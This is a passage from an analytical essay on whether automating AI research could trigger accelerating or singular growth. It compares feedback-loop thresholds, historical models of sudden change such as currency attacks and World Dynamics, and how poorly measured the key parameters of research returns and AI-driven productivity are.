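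Suppose $s$ is 0.2, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.6. The baseline loop then gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so efficiency would not accelerate without outside help. Now let $c$ be 1 and $e$ be 0.4. If a 1 percent rise in capability adds 0.1 percent to revenue, the total is 0.75 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.9, which is still below 1. If it adds 0.2 percent, the total is 1.05, although each loop alone is below 1.

A model with many technologies has too many loops to list one by one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for the general case. Progress in one field can speed up research in others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. Growth is superexponential if these technological and economic loops together overcome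 diminishing returns.

A table lists how much a 1 percent rise in each stock, such as software efficiency or computing power, would raise the yearly additions to every stock. The feedback loops pass the threshold if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures their combined strength, exceeds 1.

A simpler model from Erdil and Besiroglu shows how much an economic loop can add. In it, economic growth can accelerate without more people only if the returns to research and the exponent on capital (the percentage by which output rises with 1 percent more machines) add up to more than 1. They take the returns for the US economy as a whole to be about 0.32. When people do most of the work, the exponent on capital is about 0.3, so the total is about 0.62, which is too low. If machines can do all the work, twice as many machines might produce twice as much, which would make the exponent 1 and the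 total 1.32. Any exponent above 0.68 would be enough. Returns of 0.32 would be far too low for a loop that ran through research alone, but machines that build more machines can make up the difference.

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says that growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. This refers to increasing returns, which means that 1 percent more of everything the economy can accumulate raises output by more than 1 percent. Profitability alone is not enough, because any profitable investment returns more than it cost, and economies full of them have grown steadily.

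Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, along with just 5 percent automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough. The six-year estimate is only as reliable as the trends and elasticities behind it.

Whether a loop is above the threshold depends partly on what the model treats as fixed. A software-only model might correctly predict that progress fizzles out on today's chips, while a model of the same world that includes revenue predicts acceleration. The revenue loop is likely to be slower, because companies have to sell products and build data centres before it can raise capability. A forecast of takeoff within months therefore can't rely on the revenue loop as much as a forecast for the 2030s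 can.

### Automation, speed-up and self-sustaining acceleration

People often call these loops "recursive self-improvement", a term with no settled meaning. A note for METR by two members of Cunningham's group lists some of its uses. Some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, some require superexponential growth, and others require AI that improves itself without human involvement. By the broadest definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years, so a writer could show that it meets that definition and then draw conclusions that require a much stronger one.

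Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and distinguish automation from acceleration. AI research becomes automatable when AI systems can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Even then, companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. Self-sustaining acceleration means AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

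Fully automating research is not enough for self-sustaining acceleration, because it doesn't stop ideas from getting harder to find. In the case with $\beta$ at 0.7, AI systems did all the research and the growth rate still fell.

Nor does acceleration require full automation. Suppose that people remain essential, and that 1 percent more AI labour adds 0.8 percent to total research effort. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, it speeds up research by 0.48 percent. If $\beta$ is 0.4, the total elasticity is 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08, so progress accelerates with a fixed number of human researchers. (This only works while AI labour keeps adding 0.8 percent, which might not last if human researchers became very scarce relative to AI.)

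A speed-up is a separate effect. If AI systems that take over research provide far more labour than the people they replace, progress becomes faster immediately, whatever happens to the growth rate later. The table below compares two cases against an old trend of efficiency tripling every year. In the first, $r$ is 0.9, so growth must slow down, but automation multiplies research labour by ten on the first day. In the second, $r$ is 1.1, and automation adds no labour at the start.

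| Years after automation | Old trend | r = 0.9, ten times the labour | r = 1.1, no extra labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 38 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 9 | 540 | 12 |
| 4 | 81 | 25,000 | 330 |
| 6 | 730 | 390,000 | 47,000 |
| 8 | 6,600 | 3.4 million | 1.5 billion |

With ten times the labour, progress is at first about four times as fast as before. It then slows continuously, but returns to the old rate only after nearly seven years and a millionfold improvement. Until then, the loop below the threshold has produced better technology than the accelerating loop above it. Real algorithms might reach their limits well before a millionfold improvement, in which case the accelerating loop would never catch up.

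Showing that $r$ is below 1 therefore rules out a singularity in that model, but not a few years of extremely fast progress. If an AI company reports that its research is going four times as fast, you can't tell from the speed-up alone which side of the threshold it is on. The speed-up depends on $\lambda$ and how much labour AI has added, while the threshold also depends on $\beta$. For this reason, Davidson and Houlden's model has separate parameters for the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the remaining distance to the limits of software.

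## Checking whether the jump is derived or assumed

A feedback loop above its threshold makes growth accelerate, but how suddenly depends on the form of the equation, which modellers often choose for convenience. A jump that follows from gradual causes is better evidence than one the modeller assumed. Economists accept some models of sudden change, including the best-known one, in which a country's currency reserves fall slowly for years and then run out all at once.

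### A run on a currency

A government that promises to exchange its currency for a foreign one at a fixed rate needs a reserve of foreign money to sell. *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Krugman, 1979) describes how such a promise usually fails. Reserves decline gradually, and then, well before they would have run out at that pace, buyers suddenly take the rest.

Robert Flood and Peter Garber published a simple linear version in 1984. *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis of May 1994* (Flood and Kramer, 1996) sets it out equation by equation. Suppose the central bank has 100 in reserves and people hold 200 in domestic money. The bank creates 10 of new money a year to cover the government's budget deficit. While the exchange rate is fixed, prices and interest rates stay the same, so people don't want to hold more money than before. They exchange the extra 10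 for foreign currency, and reserves fall by 10 a year. At that pace, the reserves would last ten years.

Once the reserves are gone, the bank can't hold the rate, and the price of foreign currency starts to rise by 5 percent a year (10 divided by 200). Domestic interest rates rise to match, so holding cash becomes more costly and people want less of it. The model's equation for the demand for money is

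$$\frac{M}{P} = a_0 - a_1 i$$

where $M$ is the amount of money, $P$ is the price level, $i$ is the interest rate, $a_0$ is what people would hold if the interest rate were zero, and $a_1$ measures how strongly they respond to it. If $a_1/a_0$ is 1 year and the foreign interest rate is zero, an interest rate of 5 percent a year makes people want to hold 5 percent less money, or 10 less.

So at the moment the fixed rate ends, people want to get rid of 10 in domestic money all at once, and they do it by buying reserves from the central bank. The attack therefore comes when reserves have fallen to exactly 10, in year 9. More generally, if $R$ is the starting reserves and $m$ is the money created each year, reserves after $T$ years are $R - mT$, and the sudden drop in the demand for money is $m \times a_1/a_0$. Setting these equal gives the date of the attack:

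$$T = \frac{R}{m} - \frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

Investors have no reason to attack earlier, and they can't safely wait. The table shows what would happen if they bought all the remaining reserves at the fixed price of 1 on various dates.

| Year of attack | Reserves left | Price of foreign currency afterwards | Result for the buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 | 0.90 | 10% loss |
| 8 | 20 | 0.95 | 5% loss |
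| 9 | 10 | 1.00 | no gain or loss |
| 9.5 | 5 | 1.025 | 2.5% gain |

If everyone planned to buy in the middle of year 10, anyone who bought a day earlier could take the whole gain. Others would expect this and buy even earlier, until the purchase date moved back to the end of year 9, when there would be no gain.

Every premise in this model is gradual. The bank creates the same amount of money each year, the demand for money responds smoothly to interest rates, and investors only want to make a profit and avoid a loss. Changing how strongly people respond to interest rates also changes the size of the jump. If they respond three times as strongly, the attack comes in year 7 and takes 30 in reserves. If they don't respond at all, reserves run down smoothly to zero in year 10 without an attack.

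The jump doesn't depend on the linear equations either. *Currency Crises* (Krugman, Rogoff and colleagues, 1999) gives a more general argument. If a fixed exchange rate must eventually fail and investors know it, they will attack as soon as an attack could succeed, because any later date would offer them a sure profit. Stephen Salant had used similar reasoning in the 1970s about agencies that stockpile a commodity to keep its price steady.

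### A derived jump can still be wrong

In the currency model, the money that people hand over during the attack goes out of circulation. Flood, Garber and Kramer (1995), in *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes*, object that central banks usually put it back, which economists call sterilisation. They also argue that the standard model can't explain what happens when central banks do this. In the example, putting the money back would leave 200 in circulation, and foreign currency would be worth 1.05 after an attack at any date. Investors could profit by attacking on the first day, so the fixed rate could never last, although real ones have lasted for years. Flood and colleagues built a different model to deal with this problem.

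Central banks can also resist a speculative attack. In one week of May 1994, the Bank of Greece spent about a billion dollars, roughly a quarter of its liquid reserves, to defend the drachma. It then raised its overnight penalty rate to 185 percent, which made it very expensive to borrow drachmas and sell them, and the attack failed. In the standard model, the bank just sells reserves until it has none. Flood and Kramer still think the model identifies the underlying problem, which was that Greece was creating money to cover its deficits while trying to hold up its currency.

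In later models, a government weighs the downsides of defending the exchange rate against the downsides of giving it up. Krugman and colleagues explain that in some of these models, whether a country in middling economic condition has a crisis depends on what investors expect. Such a model can correctly describe how a crisis would happen without being able to predict whether or when one will.

### Slow and fast growth from the market for capital

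Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, applies the same kind of reasoning to economic growth by asking what return people need before they will invest more of their wealth. They want about 3 percent a year because they would rather have things now than later. They want more if they expect to get richer, because additional income is worth less to someone who will already have plenty. In Hanson's basic case, the required return is 3 percent plus the growth rate of consumption per person.

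Investors don't keep everything their projects produce, since other people can copy an invention or benefit from it in other ways. If they keep a fraction $i$ of the total return $A$, and the world uses a fraction $s$ of its capital to produce more capital, the model gives

$$A = \frac{p - n}{i - s}$$

where $p$ is the 3 percent and $n$ is population growth, 1.4 percent a year when he wrote. Growth per person is then $sA - n$. Hanson somewhat arbitrarily sets $i$ at 50 percent, which gives these results:

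| Share of capital invested, s | Total return, A | Growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| 34% (estimate for 1995) | 10% | 2% |
| 40% | 16% | 5% |
| 45% | 32% | 13% |
| 49% | 160% | 77% |

Improving technology makes more good projects available. At first people respond mainly by investing more, and growth rises slowly. But the share they invest can't go above 50 percent in this example. As the share nears that limit, further improvements mostly raise returns, and growth rises quickly. Hanson derives the slow and fast periods of growth from people's preferences and a gradual improvement in what they can invest in, rather than assuming them.

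The model also rules out some simple explanations of takeoff. Competitors race to start a promising project as soon as it is barely worth doing, and the race uses up most of the extra profit. A new technology that makes a moderate number of projects much more productive may therefore have no effect on growth. To affect growth, it has to raise the return on the worst project anyone undertakes, which means improving almost every kind of capital. Hanson found it hard to see how any single technology could do that, though he thought many together might.

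Hanson's model gives a reason for a jump, but its date for the jump is much less reliable. From rough growth figures for 1750, 1825, 1905 and 1995, he calculated that investment had risen from 13 to 68 percent of its limit. A straight line fitted to those four points reaches the limit around 2150. That date depends heavily on a parameter for how much less people value extra income as they get richer. Hanson set it at 1, but economists also commonly use 2. With that value, the same data put investment in 1995 at 97 percent of its limit, and a straight line reaches the limit around 2010, when growth did not in fact explode.

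### A jump written into the equation

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, builds the change into the equations. Human engineers improve AI at a steady percentage rate until it reaches human level. AI then takes over the engineering, and the equation switches to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^2$$

As an illustration, Kendiukhov measures AI by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, and assumes that people start 100 times ahead. AI would then catch up in about ten years and reach infinity 2.2 years later, so the singularity would come about 12 years after 2019.

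The model's stated cause, AI replacing the human engineer, doesn't explain why the exponent should be 2. Kendiukhov gets 2 by assuming that the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the engineer's intelligence, and he also considers other possibilities. If the exponent is 1.1 and growth is just as fast at the moment of the switch, the singularity comes about 22 years after AI reaches human level. If the percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, there is no singularity, and AI has improved only about threefold by the date when the original version reaches infinity.

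These alternatives suggest that the assumptions matter a lot, although Kendiukhov calls robustness to them the model's key advantage. Adding random shocks weakens the forecast further. In one set of simulations, an explosion that would have come in period 25 without shocks came in about period 26 in one run and 180 in another, and in some runs it hadn't come by period 200.

### Which equations reach infinity

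Ord examines the same problem more generally. If $f(A)$ is the speed of progress at level $A$, the time needed to reach infinity is

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{f(A)}\,dA$$

A singularity occurs if the times needed for every small gain, however high the level gets, add up to a finite total, provided that progress never stops along the way.

Under the usual equation, $dA/dt = kA^r$, with $r$ above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. When $r$ is about 1.15, the fraction is 0.9. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes 0.9 years, the one after that takes 0.81, and infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Every superexponential path under this equation ends in a singularity because its doubling times shrink in this way. Assuming that each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, as one version of the AI 2027 timelines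 forecast does, therefore means assuming a singularity.

Double-exponential growth, which stays finite, comes from $dA/dt = A \log A$. The doublings keep getting shorter, but each one shortens by a smaller percentage than the one before, and their total time grows without limit. The table shows how many years each path takes to complete a given number of doublings if the first takes one year. The $A \log A$ path starts at level 2, and its doublings would shorten more slowly from a higher starting level.

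| Doublings completed | r = 1 | r = 1.15 | A log A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 5.2 | 3 |
| 15 | 15 | 7.9 | 4 |
| 31 | 31 | 9.6 | 5 |
| Infinitely many | never | 10 | never |

In this example, the path without a singularity is far ahead of the path with one for nearly the whole ten years. The singular path catches up only after 1,023 doublings, when both technologies have improved by a factor of about $10^{308}$. Any physical limit would stop both long before then.

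Ord suggests that $A \log A$ could arise, for example, if $A$ is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to $\log A$ because researchers learn a little from one another. He admits that few equations fall between exponential growth and a singularity, and that duplicated work or ideas getting harder to find could easily push growth out of that range. On its own, this would be a minor objection to singularities.

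### The time each round takes

Ord's more important objection is that improvement happens in rounds. An AI system has to design a better chip or train a better model before anyone can use the result for the next round. He calls the length of a round the generation time. The usual equations leave it out by assuming that every gain speeds up research immediately.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, a singularity is impossible, because only a limited number of rounds can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount, however large. Growth can still be explosive. The equation $dA/dt = A^2$, starting at level 1 with time in years, reaches infinity after one year. If each round instead takes a year and adds $A^2$ at its end, the level is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and by year six it is over 10 trillion. With monthly rounds that each add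 a twelfth as much, the level is only about 7 at the end of the first year but nearly 3 trillion seven months later.

Forecasters can't tell from doubling times whether a singularity is coming. In the example with yearly rounds, the average doubling time falls from about four months in year three to about two in year four and one in year five, and keeps falling towards zero. But each round still takes a year, so the level stays finite at every date. To tell whether a singularity is possible, forecasters have to know how the generation time is changing.

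Ord's theorem covers models in which improvement comes in rounds. Capability in such a model reaches infinity at a finite date (a singularity) if and only if two conditions hold. The rounds must shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up without limit. Doing extremely well on one condition doesn't make up for failing the other.

He illustrates this with two extreme cases. In one, the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies capability by $2^A$, where $A$ is the level already reached. The total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity. In the other, round $n$ takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds only $1/n$ to capability. These times add up to a finite total, so there is a singularity. But the case with no singularity grows far faster at first. Starting from level 1, its capability after four rounds,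 or just over two years, is a number with 620 digits. In the case with a singularity, capability rises by only about 69 in the first fifty years and becomes infinite in year 101. Whether a model contains a singularity therefore indicates very little about how fast growth will be over any period that people care about.

### Solomonoff's series with a limit on speed

In Solomonoff's model, AIs speed up their own computers and reach infinite speed after four years. The model meets both of Ord's conditions. The table shows how quickly its rounds shorten.

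| Doubling | Time it takes | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2 | 1 year | 4 times |
| 3 | 6 months | 8 times |
| 4 | 3 months | 16 times |
| 10 | 34 hours | about 1,000 times |
| 20 | 2 minutes | about 1 million times |

The model's singularity depends on the rounds continuing to get shorter, but speed doesn't have to double every time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who improved on the model, found that a singularity would also follow if the machines in generation $n$ were $n^2$ times as fast as the first, but not if they were only $n$ times as fast. With doubling, someone would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers in two minutes by the twentieth round.

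Suppose instead that no generation can take less than three months. The first four doublings happen as before and take 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles every three months, so growth is exponential again, but at eight times the old pace. Speed now rises sixteenfold each year. By year ten, the computers are about 540 million times as fast as at the start, whereas the old two-year doublings would have made them 32 times as fast.

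Ord thinks AI progress could follow a similar path. Automation would shorten the rounds, and growth would accelerate until the rounds couldn't get much shorter. Capability would then grow exponentially at the new, higher rate and eventually level off as AI approached some limit on its abilities. The exponential stage also depends on the assumption that each round improves capability by the same percentage. If each round added the same absolute amount, growth would become linear once the rounds stopped shortening. If the percentage gains kept rising, growth would stay superexponential. Ord considers constant percentage gains quite plausible, but he doesn't derive them from anything about AI research.

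Ord's result is a strong objection to any forecast that relies on capability reaching infinity, or on rounds of improvement that take almost no time, but a much weaker objection to forecasts of very fast growth. He points out that even if automation only made the existing trend run ten times as fast, without changing its shape, AI would make a decade of progress every year, which he thinks could be dangerously fast.

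The analysis also shows the limits of measuring the feedback loop. If a 1 percent gain in capability currently speeds up progress by more than 1 percent, that is some evidence of acceleration to come. But a singularity also depends on what happens at every later level of capability, so measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule one out unless there is good reason to trust a particular equation. Ord suggests also tracking whether the speedup from a 1 percent gain is rising or falling, and how long each round of the loop takes. He proposes that AI companies report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

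## Checking whether the parameters have been measured

A model can derive its jump from explicit causes and still be of little use as a forecast because nobody has measured how strong those causes are. Economists argued about this problem in the 1970s over models that predicted a sudden end to growth.

### Collapse in *World Dynamics*

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *World Dynamics* in 1971. His computer model links population, capital, agriculture, natural resources and pollution. In its main run, world population peaks around 2020 and then falls because resources are running down. When Forrester sharply cut the model's resource use from 1970, industry grew for longer, and pollution built up until it caused an even steeper fall in population. A team that included Donella and Dennis Meadows built a larger model for *The Limits to Growth*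 (1972). In its standard run, industry and population collapse before 2100.

Both models are mechanistic, since a reader can double the stock of resources and watch the forecast change. But William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, objected in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973) that Forrester had no evidence for the relations between the parts. He found that none of the model's 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relations came from data or empirical studies. His title plays on "Measurement Without Theory", Koopmans's attack on Burns and Mitchell.

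Nordhaus concentrated on a few relations that mattered most. In the model, population grew faster as the material standard of living rose. He compared this with figures for real countries, where population growth falls once incomes are high enough. The model also left out technological progress and the possibility of replacing a scarce material with a plentiful one or with more capital. When he changed the assumptions about population, technology or substitution, collapse was no longer the model's natural outcome.

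When resources run out in Forrester's model, if they do at all, depends on how fast technology reduces the resources needed per unit of output. Forrester set that rate to 0 without measuring it. He gave his world enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Suppose that output grows by 2 percent a year. If each unit of output always needs the same amount of resources, the stock runs out in about 90 years. If the amount needed falls by 1 percent a year, the stock lasts 125 years, and if it falls by 2 percent, 250 years. At 3 percent the stock never runs out, because total use shrinks every year and adds up to only 100 years' worth at the 1970 rate.

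Forrester and two colleagues, Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass, replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had misread the population relation. They said the relation describes the effect of material living standards when food, crowding and pollution stay the same, but all of these differ between rich and poor countries. They argued that the model agrees with Nordhaus's data once its other effects are included. This is a fair point about how to test one relation in a large model, though it would have been stronger if Forrester had tested the relation before publishing.

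He had also long defended the use of unmeasured relations. He argued that leaving out a cause because nobody has measured it amounts to assuming that its effect is zero, which may be the one value everybody knows is wrong. I think this is right, and it applies to AI models too, since a forecast without a feedback loop assumes a loop of zero strength. But it also counts against *World Dynamics*, which assumed zero technological progress. It is reasonable to include a cause whose strength is a guess, but a result that changes with the guess is poorly supported.

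Forrester's model had population peaking around 2020, but it is still growing by 0.83 percent a year, and growth has slowed mainly because families became smaller. *The Limits to Growth* matched the data better. Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data were closest to its standard run. Gaya Herrington found in 2021 that the data were closest to two other scenarios, one in which a larger stock of resources leads to a collapse from pollution and another in which technology prevents the worst of it. Her scenarios had barely begun to diverge by 2020, so a good match so far is only weak evidence of collapse.

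### How precise the measurements must be

Models of AI capability have the same difficulty. The figures below come from the growth equation $dA/dt = kA^r$, for three technologies that all start at level 1 and initially grow at a rate that would double them every year.

| Year | r = 0.9 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 8 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 32 | 70 |
| 10 | 190 | 1,000 | 135,000 |
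| 14.4 | 1,000 | 22,000 | infinite |

After a year the paths are 2.5 percent apart, and nobody can measure progress in AI algorithms that precisely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency has been rising, which range from 1.5 to ten times a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others the whole process. An estimate that put $r$ between 0.9 and 1.1 would be good by the standards of economics, but it would still be consistent with anything from a thousandfold improvement to a singularity.

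The growth rates diverge sooner than the levels. By year three, the growth rate is 26 percent higher than at the start when $r = 1.1$ and 17 percent lower when $r = 0.9$. Even this difference would be hard to detect if investment in computing power were changing at the same time.

Models of economic output can be just as sensitive. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) put innocuous-looking parameter values into an undergraduate textbook growth model and get explosive growth within a short time. They don't believe the result, which requires, among other things, fast automation across the whole economy and buyers for everything the machines produce. They consider 4 to 5 percent a year a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. To catch innocuous-looking numbers quickly, they suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then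 working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, while growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurements of research productivity. It divides the yearly rate of progress in a field by the number of researchers, estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. This method gives the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity behind Moore's law, where transistor counts rose at a steady 35 percent or so a year. For the US economy as a whole, the summary *Ideas are getting harder to find* reports that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or about 5.1 percent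 a year.

A fall in research productivity doesn't show which side of the threshold a feedback loop is on, though people often cite these figures as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Productivity fell both for chips and for the whole economy, but the returns of about 5 for chips are far above the threshold for a fully automated loop, and the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the whole economy is far below it.

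The size of the fall also depends on measuring progress in percentages. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy finds that researchers largely agree on the data despite intense debate, but adds that the result holds when progress is "measured in a particular way". If progress is measured by the number of transistors added to a chip each year, the average chip researcher became over 100,000 times more productive. Percentages are the right choice for a question about takeoff, because acceleration means a rising percentage growth rate.

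### Returns to software research

Takeoff models need the returns for AI software, for which there is less evidence. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho tried several statistical methods on cases that included Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records. They estimated returns somewhat below 1 for Stockfish. Their estimates for other software were mostly higher, with wide margins of error. For AI software, the Forethought report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, found that the returns were probably above 1.

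Cunningham and colleagues read both studies as evidence that software progress would not accelerate without help from AI. The optimistic conclusion comes only from adding the feedback loop in which better software supplies more research labour.

The table shows the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collected the efficiency estimates. They also report that the staff of leading AI companies has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

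| Yearly rise in efficiency | Returns if effort doubles each year | Returns if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (early training, small models) | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times (early training, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.83 |
| 3 times (early training, earlier estimate) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all stages, 2026 estimate) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Every row is based on a published estimate, yet the returns range from 0.37 to 3.3. Part of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count. The lower figures leave out all the work companies do on a model after its first stage of training, which is now a large share of what they do. The higher figures rely on guesses about computing power, because companies have mostly stopped publishing how much they use.

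The difference between the first two rows also matters because Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that new algorithms helped large models more than small ones. Efficiency figures from a period when models were growing quickly may therefore be too high for a forecast in which AI systems improve software on a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this bias toward large models might reflect what companies chose to work on. Companies had little reason to look for algorithms that suited small models while they could afford bigger ones, and might find more of them if chips became scarce.

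### The 15 percent threshold

The returns to research are only one of the three numbers in the loop condition. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate all three, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. They set the returns at 1 because they assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. They estimate from Epoch AI's data on past models that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score, and they assume that ten times the algorithmic efficiency would do the same.

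The remaining number is how much one extra point raises research effort. The paper has almost no direct evidence for this, so it calculates how large the number would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. With chips fixed, a year in which efficiency triples adds about 7 points to the index, and that gain took a tripling of research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if 7 extra points are enough to triple research effort again. That requires an increase per point of about 15 percent in logarithmic terms, or about 17 percent with ordinary compounding. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so under this model the company would be at the threshold if switching to the newer version made its research that much more productive.

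One estimate uses the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Studies at the time had not established that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's own staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, a year's gain in algorithms raises research effort 1.9-fold, but acceleration would require a threefold increase.

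Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in their note for METR, and say that the effect of capability on research is its most uncertain part. It is easy to see how loose by changing one input at a time:

| Assumption | Effort gained per point | Strength of the loop (threshold 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold productivity, returns of 1 | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency rises tenfold a year, so returns are 2.1 | 9% | 1.18 |
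| All of the gain came in the last 8 points | 17% | 1.13 |
| Productivity only doubled | 4% | 0.28 |
| Productivity rose fourfold, but people are a third of research effort | 3% | 0.19 |

The published result is below the threshold, but two of these changes push it above, and both are plausible. The tenfold figure is the most recent estimate on the paper's list, though effort may have grown faster over the same period, which would lower the returns again. On timing, Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 probably understates the current gain.

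The last two rows support the opposite conclusion, and I find them more persuasive. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. People can even report a speedup when AI has slowed them down. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20 percent faster. Faster engineers also don't speed up the experiments that research needs. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model.

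The paper also describes a second way to estimate the missing number, using spending. The estimate depends on the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems as researchers, and on the value of a smarter system compared with more copies of an old one. Older data from Epoch AI suggest that one extra point on the index is worth about 16 to 35 percent more copies. At 35 percent, the loop would pass the threshold if a company spent slightly more than half its research budget on running AI researchers. At 16 percent, even the whole budget would fall just short. Nobody outside the companies knows the share. It is probably still small, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the portion of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

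### More pessimistic estimates

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in 2026 that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the published calibration, less than a doubling would be enough. But if the reported productivity gains are discounted, as in the last row of the table above, the same equation gives a shortfall of about fivefold, which is close to Naam's range.

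Naam's most useful evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80 percent of the time was about 15 minutes, and it was no longer in July than over the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. Judging by capability scores, that length would be around four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models. Naam concedes that the two measures use different tasks.

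This is good evidence that AI systems could not yet do research alone. It is less informative about the strength of the loop, because a system that constantly needs correcting can still save its user a lot of time. The lack of a trend is also hard to interpret. Researchers probably give better models harder work, so the success rate could stay level while the models became more useful.

*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam's follow-up, examines the assumption that more copies of an AI system mean proportionally more research labour. He finds that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster but helps much less with solving harder ones, and that the measured gains are far smaller than takeoff models assume. METR got a similar result when it had agents speed up the training of a small language model. People who had worked on the same problem estimated that each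 1 percent of extra speed cost about 2,500 dollars in human labour. The agents' first improvements cost less, but the agents had nearly stopped finding new ones after a few thousand dollars had been spent. Their results came from a single run, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of research.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) measured effort by spending. They found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress cost more than the last. Using an economic model, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with chips, this doesn't show whether the loop is above or below the threshold. Part of the rising cost may also come from the scale used to measure progress. If 15 points on a capability index always take ten times the compute, each point costs more than the last even when algorithms are no harder to improve.

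These estimates disagree mostly because researchers define progress and effort differently, and because they differ in how far they trust people's reports of their own productivity. Better statistics can't do much about either problem while the underlying records are private. Whether computing power can replace researchers is just as unsettled. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

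### What AI companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that they think companies could release without much harm to their business. The most valuable would be how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Disclosing the training compute of models since 2024 would narrow estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and separate counts of researchers and engineers would be more useful than a count of total staff.

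Filling some of the gaps requires experiments. A company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff alone achieved almost nothing, cheap AI researchers would not help much either.

Companies may resist releasing the most important figures. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence because it might help competitors. Without that evidence, outsiders can't recalculate the estimate with different assumptions, as they can with the 15 percent threshold.

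A randomised trial of two models would test the threshold most directly, and the company would only have to publish the difference in output. The models should differ widely in capability. If they were one point apart, the trial would have to distinguish a 9 percent gain in research productivity from a 15 percent gain, which is probably hopeless when research output varies so much from month to month. If they were eight points apart, the same rates per point would make research either 2 or 3.4 times as fast.

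## Looking for constraints that would stop the acceleration

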